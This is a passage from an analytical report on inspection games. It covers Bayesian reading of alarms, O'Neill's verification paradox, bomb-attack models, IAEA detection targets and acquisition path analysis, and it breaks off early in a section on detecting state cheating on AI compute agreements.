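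The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, where there was already hardly any evasion. An announcement can therefore change behaviour when the inspectee had thought detection unlikely, but it has little effect when detection is already almost certain. The experiment compares people who received a warning with people who did not, so it does not show how much of the effect would survive if the authority often failed to carry out the audits it had announced.

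### From individuals to states

These experiments can show which way a change in penalties or inspection incentives pushes people who face a real temptation, but not a state's gain ratio or the detection probability that would deter it. In Leipzig the experimenters set the gains and losses themselves, and every detected theft led to a fine. A government that breaks a treaty may not know what the breach is worth, and has to guess whether other states would respond at all.

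The subjects also saw the result of each of 30 rounds and still learned slowly, while a state may face a comparable decision only once in a generation. It is therefore doubtful that treaty violations would settle at the exact rate the formula gives. But governments have analysts and intelligence services to work out whether an inspectorate has become lax, so they may be quicker than students to exploit it.

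Random matching probably makes the inspector's job harder in the laboratory than in international politics. The Leipzig subjects met new partners in every round, so they could not build a reputation for vigilance. States deal with the same inspectorate for decades, and Wagner and Knoepfle find that under this condition compliance can last without a binding promise.

The Leipzig data also suggest that types differ in more than their material payoffs. All the potential thieves faced the same gains and fines, yet some stole much more consistently than others. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, if a typical subject stole half the time, one who was a standard deviation more inclined to steal would do so about three-quarters of the time. An inspector that estimated a rival's gain ratio from military or economic advantage alone could therefore misjudge how inclined the rival is to cheat,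 and unlike the subjects in the experiment, it would not have 30 rounds to discover the mistake.

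## What do alarms and clean inspections reveal about the rival's type?

An inspector that deals with the same state for years can use its inspection results to revise its beliefs about that state. Under Bayes' rule, the inspector multiplies the odds of a violation by the strength of the evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the state violated divided by the probability of seeing it if the state complied.

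### What an alarm reveals

Suppose the inspector puts the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, the detection probability p is 0.8 and the false alarm probability α is 0.05. The chance of a violation that sets off an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. After an alarm, the probability of a violation is therefore

0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64.

Although the system flags only one complier in twenty, more than a third of its alarms are false, because compliance is nine times as likely as violation to begin with. An alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.8/0.05 = 16, raising them from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9. If there is no alarm, the probability of a violation falls to about 2 per cent.

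After the same alarm, an inspector that started at 1 per cent would put the probability at 14 per cent, and one that started at 50 per cent would put it at 94 per cent. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that two groups can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence even when both think rationally.

O'Neill also objects to treating detection as yes or no, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose, as in the earlier seismic example, that a state tests at either a legal 150 kilotons or an illegal 300, the uncertainty factor is 2 and the alarm threshold is 200 kilotons. An inspector that starts with a 10 per cent probability that the test is illegal should move to about 32 per cent if it knows only that the estimate crossed the threshold. If it knows the estimate was 400 kilotons, it should move to 79 per cent. An estimate just over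 200 should lower the probability to about 7 per cent, because a legal test is more likely than an illegal one to produce that reading. The inspector should therefore update on the estimate itself, not only on whether it crossed the threshold.

To learn about the rival's gains, the inspector also has to work out which types would have violated, namely those whose gain ratio exceeds the odds of detection. Under belief C from earlier, gain ratios of 0.25, 1 and 19 have probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. At a detection probability of 0.8, only the type with a ratio of 19 violates, and an alarm raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.40. The other two types both comply, so a false alarm is equally likely with either, and their probabilities fall in the same proportion.

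### When every alarm is false

If inspection deters every type of rival, the prior probability of a violation is zero, and Bayes' rule leaves it at zero whatever the inspection result. Every alarm is then false. But an inspector that ignored alarms for this reason would remove the penalty for violating, and the types deterred only by that penalty would start to violate.

An inspector may prefer to ignore alarms even when the prior probability of a violation is above zero. In the two-type example, the inspector saves 80 by acting on a true alarm. Suppose the inspector loses 20 by acting on a false one. Acting is then worthwhile only if the probability of a violation after the alarm is above 20 per cent. With an alarm of strength 16, this requires a prior above about 1.5 per cent. If deterrence lowers the prior to 1 per cent, the inspector would therefore rather not act on such an alarm.

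The commitment problem from the last section applies to the decision to accuse as well as the decision to inspect. O'Neill notes that a committed inspector must sometimes accuse a state that it does not believe has cheated, and declines to assume such commitment unless a modeller can identify something in politics that enforces it.

The inspector can ease the problem by running a second check after an alarm, which it can justify without believing that the state is guilty. *Inspector Leadership* observes that both players want to avoid false alarms, so an innocent state has a reason to cooperate. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, two alarms raise a 10 per cent prior probability of guilt to about 97 per cent. But punishing only after two alarms lowers the effective detection probability from 0.8 to 0.64, and the highest gain ratio that the system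 can deter from about 4 to 1.8. To preserve deterrence, the second check must almost never clear a violator, so it has to be much more thorough than the first.

Repeated alarms should also make the inspector doubt that it has deterred everyone. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the state violates in every period at one in a thousand. One alarm raises this to 1.6 per cent, a second to 20 per cent and a third to 80 per cent, again if the errors are independent. If the inspector had started at exactly zero, no number of alarms would change its estimate, even if the state was violating in every period.

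### What a clean record proves

Suppose a rival has a gain ratio of 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise a gain ratio of 0.25, and there are no false alarms. If the detection probability is 0.5, the more tempted type violates in every period, and each violation has an even chance of escaping notice. After three clean periods, the probability of that type is

(0.3 × 0.5³)/(0.3 × 0.5³ + 0.7) = 0.0375/0.7375,

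or about 5 per cent. If the detection probability is 0.8, both types comply, so the record cannot tell them apart.

| Clean periods | Probability of the tempted type when p = 0.5 | Probability of the tempted type when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If an inspector forgets that its own system deters the tempted type, it might assume that a tempted state would cheat every period, with a four-in-five chance of being caught each time. After three clean periods, it would then put the probability of the tempted type at 0.3 per cent, when the correct figure is still 30 per cent.

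If the inspector then cut the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.5 to save money, the tempted type would no longer be deterred. The chance of a violation in the next period would be 30 per cent, and a violation would go undetected half the time. In the two-type example, the higher detection probability was best whenever the probability of facing the tempted type exceeded 0.21. No number of clean periods at a detection probability of 0.8 would lower the probability of facing that type below this cutoff.

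A clean record is evidence against types that would have violated under the inspections in place. Three clean periods at a detection probability of 0.8 cut the probability of a type with a gain ratio of 19 from 4 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. This is a reason not to raise the detection probability, but it does not justify lowering it.

Wagner and Knoepfle model an extreme case in which the inspectee reports its own lapses truthfully, so inspections never find anything new. It reports truthfully only because the inspections continue.

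### Relaxing inspections to learn more

An inspector could learn more by inspecting less. *How often should you open the door?* (Ichino and Muehlheusser, 2003) analyses this idea for workers on probation. Some workers always make an effort, while others shirk when it pays. The firm can dismiss a worker cheaply during probation but not afterwards, and it announces how likely it is to check on each worker.

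Suppose that a permanent job is worth twice the highest possible cost of effort, and that a potential shirker's own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and that maximum. If the firm checks with a probability of 50 per cent or more, every potential shirker works hard until probation ends, and the firm identifies none of them. The firm learns most by checking with a probability of 25 per cent. Half of the potential shirkers then shirk, and the firm catches a quarter of those, or one in eight of all potential shirkers. Even if checks were free, checking more often would teach the firm less, because fewer potential shirkers would shirk and it would catch fewer of them overall.

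Ichino and Muehlheusser cite evidence that workers differ in this way. In a 2003 study, Ichino and Riphahn compared the absences of new employees at a large Italian bank during and after probation. They found that 42 per cent were never absent, while absences among the others rose on average once probation ended.

The argument applies poorly to serious treaty violations. In the model, work done during probation hardly matters, so the firm can tolerate some shirking, but a violation during a treaty's trial period may be the harm the treaty exists to prevent. The test is also weak, since seven in eight potential shirkers pass it in the example even when the firm checks at the best rate. The test makes more sense for minor obligations, such as filing declarations on time, if breaking them signals a willingness to break the important ones.

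A small reduction in the detection probability is a safer test of the rival's type than a large one. An inspector who lowers it from 0.8 to 0.75 stops deterring only types with gain ratios between 3 and 4, and still catches three in four of their violations. An inspector who lowers it straight to 0.2 also stops deterring types with gain ratios between 0.25 and 3, and misses four in five violations. But a state that expects each clean result to bring a further reduction has a reason to comply until inspections are rare, as Ichino and Muehlheusser's shirkers do until they have permanent jobs.

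### A state that refuses inspection

So far the rival has had to admit inspectors. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies a state that can refuse them, facing an enemy that may attack its facilities. The state knows how much harm it would suffer by opening its facilities, for example by losing standing at home or revealing secrets to neighbours. The enemy knows only the odds that this harm is large or small. The state would rather be attacked than open its facilities if the harm is large, but would rather open them if it is small.

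The game runs in this order:

1. The state secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it does not build, it may open its facilities to prove it.
2. If it opens, the enemy does not attack and the game ends.
3. If it stays closed, the enemy's intelligence system gives a signal of "bomb" or "no bomb", which is correct with a known probability, the system's accuracy.
4. The enemy attacks or holds back.

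In Jelnov and colleagues' numerical example, the state gets 1 if it has a bomb that survives, 0.15 if it has no bomb and is not attacked, 0.10 if it has no bomb and is attacked, and 0 if an attack destroys its bomb. The enemy gets 1 if there is neither a bomb nor an attack, 0.7 if it destroys a bomb, 0.2 if it attacks when there is no bomb, and 0 if it leaves a bomb in place.

In equilibrium, a closed state builds with a probability that leaves the enemy indifferent between attacking and holding back after one of the two signals. The enemy loses 0.8 by attacking a state without a bomb and gains 0.7 by attacking one with a bomb, so it is indifferent when it believes there is a bomb with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent. The table applies the paper's formulas to these payoffs.

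| Accuracy | Chance that a closed state is building | Enemy's belief in a bomb after a "bomb" signal | Chance of attack after "bomb" | Chance of attack after "no bomb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0 |

The enemy's behaviour changes at a signal accuracy of about 0.86. (The paper prints 0.818, but its formula gives 0.857.) Below that point, the enemy always attacks after a "bomb" signal and sometimes after "no bomb". Above it, the enemy never attacks after "no bomb" and sometimes holds back after "bomb".

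As the intelligence system improves, the state at first becomes more likely to build a bomb. When the system is poor, the enemy sometimes attacks even after a "no bomb" signal, which helps deter the state from building. As the signal becomes more reliable, the enemy will keep attacking after it only if building has become more common. Past the changeover, the state knows that the system will probably expose a bomb, so the chance of building drops sharply and then falls towards zero.

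This reversal occurs only for a state that wants the bomb badly. If its payoffs from having no bomb, with and without an attack, add up to 1 or more, it is cautious however accurate the intelligence is, and better intelligence always makes it less likely to build.

The accuracy of the enemy's intelligence also affects what a refusal reveals. At an accuracy of 0.8, the low-cost state in the example opens its facilities, so a refusal proves that the state is the high-cost type, but not that it has a bomb, since 18 per cent of the states that refuse have none. At an accuracy of 0.9, the low-cost state also refuses, because the intelligence system will probably clear it without the cost of opening its facilities, so a refusal reveals nothing about the state's type.

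A state with no bomb may refuse inspection because of the cost. Jelnov and colleagues stress that, at the lower accuracy, its enemy then attacks 37.5 per cent of the time even when the intelligence system correctly signals that there is no bomb. Mistaken attacks become rarer as accuracy improves, so the state never loses from being spied on more accurately and usually gains. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it might even benefit from leaking information about itself.

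These results assume that both sides know how accurate the intelligence is. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) assumes that only the enemy knows this, and that a state that builds a bomb can jam the signal. Better jamming makes the enemy more willing to attack, which leaves a closed state worse off, and more states choose to open. How often the state builds depends on its estimate of the enemy's accuracy. A state that overestimates this accuracy may build less often and so avoid an attack it would otherwise have provoked.

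### Why better verification can give more doubtful findings

In the table above, raising the signal's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the enemy's belief in a bomb after a "bomb" signal from 95 to 53 per cent, so a more reliable signal leaves the enemy less certain. Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge that one of their results resembles earlier findings by Wittman and O'Neill, and O'Neill's paper is about this effect.

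In O'Neill's model, the inspectee knows how much it would gain from successful cheating. The inspector doesn't, and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The inspectee loses 1 if the inspector accuses it of a real violation, so its gain equals its gain ratio. The inspector sees an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent" before deciding whether to accuse. O'Neill compares two such indicators.

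| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "guilty" if there is a violation | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Chance of "guilty" if there is none | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a violation in equilibrium | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Probability of a violation after "guilty" | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a violation after "innocent" | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With the better indicator, the strength of a "guilty" reading rises from 1.5 to 7.6. If the inspectee kept violating as often as before, that reading would be correct about 90 per cent of the time. But the better indicator deters most violations, so the prior odds of a violation fall from above 1 to about 0.13. This fall offsets the stronger reading, and the inspector who sees "guilty" is left with about even odds that a violation occurred. O'Neill imagines the inspector asking, "Would they dare do such a thing in the face of our better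 verification?"

The 50 per cent figure comes from the inspector's payoffs. With the improved indicator, the inspector accuses after about 62 per cent of "guilty" readings, so it must be indifferent between accusing and staying silent. It is indifferent when the probability it assigns to a violation equals the harm from a false accusation, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm it avoids by accusing a real violator. In O'Neill's example the two harms are equal. If a missed violation did nine times as much harm as a false accusation, the inspector would be indifferent at a probability of 10 per cent. Nine in ten "guilty" readings could then be false even if the system was working well.

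O'Neill concludes that officials should not judge a verification system by how certain its findings leave them. With the improved indicator, only the decision after a "guilty" reading is harder, while violations are much rarer, an "innocent" reading is far more reassuring and the inspector's average payoff is higher.

More thorough verification can also produce doubtful findings for a simpler reason, which O'Neill credits to an earlier author, Meyer. A more sensitive system picks up small events that inspectors would once have missed. The parties may then argue about the details of each missile rather than whether a state has too many. The number of unresolved questions may not fall, but the questions concern less important parts of the treaty.

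A better indicator can increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the improvement comes almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The chance of a "guilty" reading for a compliant state falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while the chance for a violator rises only from 0.44 to 0.46. The inspector becomes more cautious about accusing, the inspectee anticipates this, and the probability of a violation rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both sides still prefer the new indicator, because the inspector now accuses a compliant state about 10 per cent of the time instead of 24.

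O'Neill uses the same model to ask how an inspector should treat evidence of a violation that would have been unusually costly to carry out, such as a secret test at a difficult site. The cost makes a violation less plausible, but a state might choose the site precisely because nobody would suspect it. If the extra cost is a given, and not something the state chose in order to mislead, the state is less likely to cheat, and the inspector should demand stronger evidence before accusing it.

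## How do nuclear inspectors set detection targets when a state's intentions are unknown?

The IAEA has faced this problem for half a century. It still aims to deter states "by the risk of early detection", but it sets its targets without estimating what any state would gain from cheating. The targets specify how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors must notice the loss, and how likely they should be to notice it.

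### How much and how soon

The amount that matters is the significant quantity, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For less enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

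The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA uses these estimates:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, and for scrap
- 1 to 3 months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel
- 3 to 12 months for less enriched uranium.

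These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has the rest of the weapon ready. This assumption is pessimistic about the state's abilities but doesn't cover its intentions.

The inspection goal at each facility therefore has two components. The quantity component requires inspectors to do enough to conclude that no significant quantity went missing over an accounting period. The timeliness component requires them to check periodically for an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity all at once.

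The deadline affects deterrence because p is the chance of finding a violation in time to respond. Suppose inspectors visit a store at random moments, once a month on average, and each visit has a 90 per cent chance of finding a diversion. If the store holds plutonium metal that takes 10 days to convert, p is only about 0.26, which is enough to deter a state with a gain ratio up to about 0.35. If it holds used fuel that takes 60 days to convert, the same visits raise p to about 0.83 and deter a state with a gain ratio up to about 5.

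### What the planned probabilities would deter

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store, so the IAEA gives them a formula for the size of a random sample:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

Here N is the number of items, β is the chance of a miss that planners will accept, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity. The common planning levels for the detection probability, 1 − β, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which the IAEA calls low, medium and high.

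Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg, so D is 4. The table gives the sample for each level of detection probability, p, and the largest gain ratio it would deter. The gain ratios are this report's calculations, not IAEA figures, and equal the odds p/(1 − p), assuming that every detection leads to punishment.

| Level | Planned detection probability | Containers to check out of 100 | Largest gain ratio deterred |
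|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 16 | 1 |
| High | 0.9 | 44 | 9 |

The IAEA warns that the actual detection probability may be lower than planned, because the formula covers only the chance of picking a falsified item, and the inspector must still recognise it. A state can exploit this gap by taking half a kilogram from each of 16 containers instead of emptying four. A sample of 14 is then enough to include at least one of the 16 with a probability of 0.9, but the inspector's instruments must detect that a quarter of the contents is missing. If they do so four times in five and the sample includes only one such container, p falls to 0.72 and the largest gain ratio deterred falls from 9 to about 2.6. Planners therefore divide the sample among methods of different precision, with a few very exact measurements to catch small losses.

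Measurement error is a further difficulty at plants that process powders and liquids. Inspectors there compare the amount of material implied by the records with the amount the operator measures. The error makes the difference, called material unaccounted for, nonzero even when no material has been diverted. The IAEA fixes the false alarm probability α before testing, generally at a small value such as 1 per cent, to limit the false anomalies that inspectors must investigate.

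With α at 1 per cent and normally distributed errors, an alarm requires a measured loss of at least 2.33 standard deviations. Detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium with a probability of 0.9 then requires a standard deviation of no more than about 2.2 kg. If a plant handles 800 kg between stocktakings and measures it with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 8 kg, the detection probability is about 0.09. This deters cheating only up to a gain ratio of 0.1.

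Inspectors could raise the detection probability to 0.5 by sounding the alarm at 8 kg, but they would then accuse an honest plant about 16 per cent of the time. In Avenhaus's leadership model, inspectors set the false alarm probability at the level needed to deter cheating, whereas the IAEA chooses that probability first. Where measurement is poor, inspectors also need other safeguards, such as seals and cameras.

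### Planning as if a violation were certain

Inspectors can avoid judging intentions by assuming that the state will commit a violation and working out how to detect it soonest. This makes the game zero-sum, since the state wants the longest possible delay before detection and the inspector wants the shortest. The calculation doesn't include the state's gain from cheating or its penalty for being caught.

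In the earlier example from Avenhaus and Krieger, inspectors add one surprise visit to their year-end check, after the first, second or third quarter. The table gives the number of quarters until detection, assuming that the visit catches any violation under way and that the state must choose in advance when to start.

| The violation starts | Visit after quarter 1 | Visit after quarter 2 | Visit after quarter 3 |
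|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After quarter 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After quarter 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After quarter 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the inspector always comes at mid-year, a state that starts in January has two quarters before detection. Choosing each date with equal probability does no better. The best plan uses the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which make the first three starting dates equally good for the state. The expected delay is then

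1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 = 11/6,

or about 1.83 quarters. The improvement over a fixed mid-year visit is about two weeks, at no extra cost.

An inspectorate can defend such a plan to any member state because it requires no judgement about any particular state. But the inspector cannot tell whether 1.83 quarters is short enough to deter cheating without considering the political payoffs again, as Avenhaus and Krieger do in a separate chapter on legal behaviour, effectiveness and efficiency. If the penalty is worth only one and a half quarters of undetected violation, the state cheats even under the best plan available. The inspector cannot learn this from the zero-sum calculation, or use it to decide whether a second extra visit is worth the cost.

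*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) analyzes timeliness and deterrence together for agreements with a critical time, the longest that a violation may go undetected before the agreement has failed. The inspector has a fixed number of visits, and its tests can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The paper derives the conditions under which an inspection plan can deter violations. When those conditions fail, rescheduling the visits cannot help, and deterrence requires more visits, better instruments or a heavier penalty.

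The IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect cheating. This expectation is sound across many states whose gains from cheating are unknown, because raising the detection probability p can lead more types of state to comply, and never fewer. It can mislead when applied to a single state, whose behavior doesn't change until p reaches the level needed to deter it.

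### From facilities to whole states

For years the IAEA applied the same inspection schedule in every state. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, prescribe how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. The premise is that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else the inspectors know about it.

In the early 1990s, it emerged that inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. This showed the weakness of relying on checks of declared material, since even perfect checks could not reveal plants that a state had never declared. The IAEA began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole, and since 2004 it has called this the State-level concept.

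Planning now starts from acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. Its path has four steps:

1. Divert uranium from the conversion plant.
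2. Make the uranium into targets at a secret workshop.
3. Irradiate the targets in the reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium.
4. Separate the plutonium at a secret plant.

Inspectors set a technical objective for detecting each step and give each objective a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. These targets can differ between states because their facilities and skills differ.

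The same planning levels deter larger gains from cheating when a violation takes several steps. If inspectors have an independent 0.2 chance of detecting each of four steps, the probability of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. That is enough to deter a state with a gain ratio of up to about 1.4, compared with 0.25 for a single step. With a 0.5 chance at each step, the probability rises to about 0.94 and the gain ratio to 15. A state that already holds separated plutonium has fewer steps to take, so each remaining step needs a higher detection target.

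This reasoning supports lighter inspections in some states. When the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activities in a state that has accepted its wider inspection powers, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect certain facilities less than the Safeguards Criteria would require. Technical limits justify this better than the state's clean record does, because a state that complies under strict inspection may still cheat under lax inspection, like the tempted type in the earlier example. Used fuel is of little use to a state without a secret plant to process it, so a good chance of discovering such a plant can make up for fewer visits to the fuel. That works only while the chance of discovery stays high, and only if a state that deceives inspectors at one step isn't likely to deceive them at the next.

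### A game over acquisition paths

Dividing a budget among states or paths is also a game, since a state will look for the path that inspectors have neglected. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) models the division among several states, each a separate player, to determine when the shares are enough to deter them. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) models the paths within one state and measures the inspectorate's effectiveness by its expected payoff in equilibrium.

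Listner, Canty and colleagues describe a model of this second kind in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. They draw a map in which points are forms of nuclear material and arrows are processes that turn one form into another. A state can divert material from a declared plant, misuse such a plant, import material secretly or build a hidden plant. Experts grade each process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The length of an arrow is the average of its three grades, and the length of a path is the sum of its arrows' lengths.

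The gain from succeeding on path i is

dᵢ = l₁/lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the length of that path and l₁ is the length of the shortest one. The shortest path is thus worth 1 and a path twice as long is worth 0.5. On the inspector's side, experts estimate the cost of each technical objective and the chance that it will miss a violation. The remaining payoffs are the familiar ones, with a loss of b for a state that is caught. A program then finds the Nash equilibrium. With an undetected violation set at −1 for the inspector, effectiveness is 100 per cent plus the inspector's equilibrium payoff.

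In an invented example, a state has two paths, of lengths 2 and 4, so its gains are 1 and 0.5, and b is 1. The inspector can watch only one path at a time, with a detection probability of 0.9, and never raises a false alarm. If it splits its time evenly, p is 0.45 on each path, and the short one yields the state 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average. If it watches the short path 60 per cent of the time, p is 0.54 there and 0.36 on the long path. Both paths then yield less than zero, so the state complies and effectiveness is 100 per cent. The inspector has no reason to inspect less once the state complies, because in the model the cost of inspection limits the budget but is not part of the payoffs.

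If b is instead 0.5 and everything technical stays the same, deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.67 on the short path and 0.5 on the long one, but the inspector has only 0.9 to divide between them. In equilibrium the state always violates and takes each path half the time. If a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, effectiveness drops to 22.5 per cent. Whether the plan deters therefore depends on b, a political estimate, as well as on the technical grades and costs on the map.

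The formula for dᵢ gives the shortest path a value of exactly 1 in every state, however easy or hard that path is. If analysts also use the same b for every state, all states have the same gain ratio on their best path. Inspectors can then use the model to divide effort among one state's paths, but not to judge which state is more tempted to cheat.

Researchers have tried versions of the method on realistic cases. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* applies it to a hypothetical state, and *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) covers a single enrichment plant. It takes its detection probabilities from a simulation and weights them by the quantity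 and quality of the material the state would get.

The weakest input is the probability of finding an undeclared plant. Listner and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate it. A full set of measures catches 90 per cent of diversions at declared sites, so the simplest way is to assume the same rate for hidden plants, and 45 per cent if inspectors apply half the measures. They admit that such figures are almost impossible to validate, and the choice between them matters, because a 45 per cent chance of detection deters a state only if its gain ratio is no more than 0.8.

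Counting past successes and failures would be better, but known cases are few, and the count omits undiscovered violations. A more careful method splits the analysis of information into five stages, from planning to reporting, and estimates the errors at each. If each stage works 90 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds 59 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter a state with a gain ratio of up to about 1.4. Analysts satisfied with 90 per cent at each stage may not realise how low the overall rate is.

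### Equal treatment or beliefs about states

When inspection plans differ between states, the states being inspected want to know why. In September 2013, several member states questioned the State-level concept at meetings of the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the secretariat held six technical meetings with members in the following year. Its later assurances suggest what had worried them. The IAEA promised that the concept would bring no new obligations, that the agency would check information from third parties rigorously, and that it did not intend to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another.

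It also limited the facts about a state that may influence a plan to six "State-specific factors":

- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear facilities and technical capabilities
- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as inspections at short notice
- how well the state cooperates
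- the IAEA's past experience of inspecting it.

The IAEA does not include a state's motives, rivalries or form of government among the factors it uses to set detection targets. It says that path analysis involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow a path.

Inspectors have good reasons for this restraint. Evidence about intentions is hard to test, and much of it would come from the intelligence services of a state's rivals. Inspectors also depend on governments' cooperation, and a government they had rated as likely to cheat would have less reason to cooperate. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally conceived with an emphasis on objectivity, and uses this to argue for a formal, quantified method.

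The main reason to use beliefs is that they can save visits. Suppose 95 states have a gain ratio of 0.25 and five have a ratio of 4, and each visit independently has a one-in-five chance of detecting cheating. Deterrence takes one visit for each state in the first group and eight for each in the second. An inspectorate that knows which states are in which group needs 95 + 40 = 135 visits, while one that treats all states alike needs 800. Such savings matter to the IAEA, which reported in 2014 that the nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 14 per cent in five years and that its resources had not kept pace with its work.

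The saving depends on sorting the states correctly. A tempted state in the wrong group would receive one visit and face a 20 per cent chance of detection, so it would cheat. As the earlier two-type example showed, even a 2 per cent chance of facing a tempted state can justify the higher target when a missed violation is harmful enough, as a secret nuclear weapon plausibly would be. An inspectorate that can't tell the five states from the others would then do better to inspect all 100 strictly, if it had the money.

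Beliefs are also hard to keep out of the statistics. Listner and colleagues aim for "differentiation without discrimination", but one of their methods for estimating the chance of finding a hidden plant uses Bayes' rule, which requires a prior probability that the state is running one. They write that analysts would have to give every state the same prior to avoid discrimination, "although this hardly reflects reality". An equal prior is still a belief, and it overstates the danger from some states and understates it from others. Analysts who use it will need stronger evidence than they should before they suspect the state most tempted to cheat.

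The last two of the six factors also come close to being beliefs about a state's character. Late reports or obstruction make it harder to reassure inspectors, and may also mean that the state is hiding something. The IAEA can respond to the lack of reassurance without voicing that suspicion. Cooperation is weaker evidence that a state is honest, because a state tempted to cheat has a reason to cooperate if it expects good relations to bring fewer visits.

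The IAEA now applies its goals in a standard way across states and varies the inspection effort. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool for the groups of IAEA staff who evaluate each state. The tool takes the agency's coverage goals for acquisition paths, derives a performance target for each step, and gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet it. Two states with different facilities can therefore receive very different numbers of visits, and the inspectorate can explain the difference without referring to how much it trusts either state.

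If two states have the same coverage goal, the inspectorate is assuming that deterring cheating up to the same gain ratio is enough for both. A goal of 0.9 would deter cheating at ratios up to 9, so the assumption would do little harm. With a goal of 0.5, a state with a ratio of 2 would have reason to cheat.

The promise of equal treatment also applies only among states with the same type of safeguards agreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under its safeguards, and those for the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered only selected facilities. The largest differences in inspection here come from what each state has agreed to, not from estimates of how tempted it is to cheat.

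## How likely is it that cheating on an AI compute agreement would be detected?

A state could cheat on a compute agreement, which limits the computing power used to develop AI, in two main ways. It could carry out a forbidden training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, at a declared data centre and pass it off as permitted work. Or it could leave some chips out of its declaration and use them to train a model at a secret data centre.

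In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspector's job the same way. The inspector has to confirm that a state's declared large-scale uses of computing power are what the state claims, and that there are no undeclared ones. The paper covers uses that involve thousands of AI chips for several months, and draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

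### What a detection probability has to specify

A detection probability p for a compute agreement applies only to a particular size of violation, time allowed to find it, and level of effort by the state to hide it.

A state with more chips finishes a training run sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. They measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table is based on training runs achieving 40 per cent of that rate.

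| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
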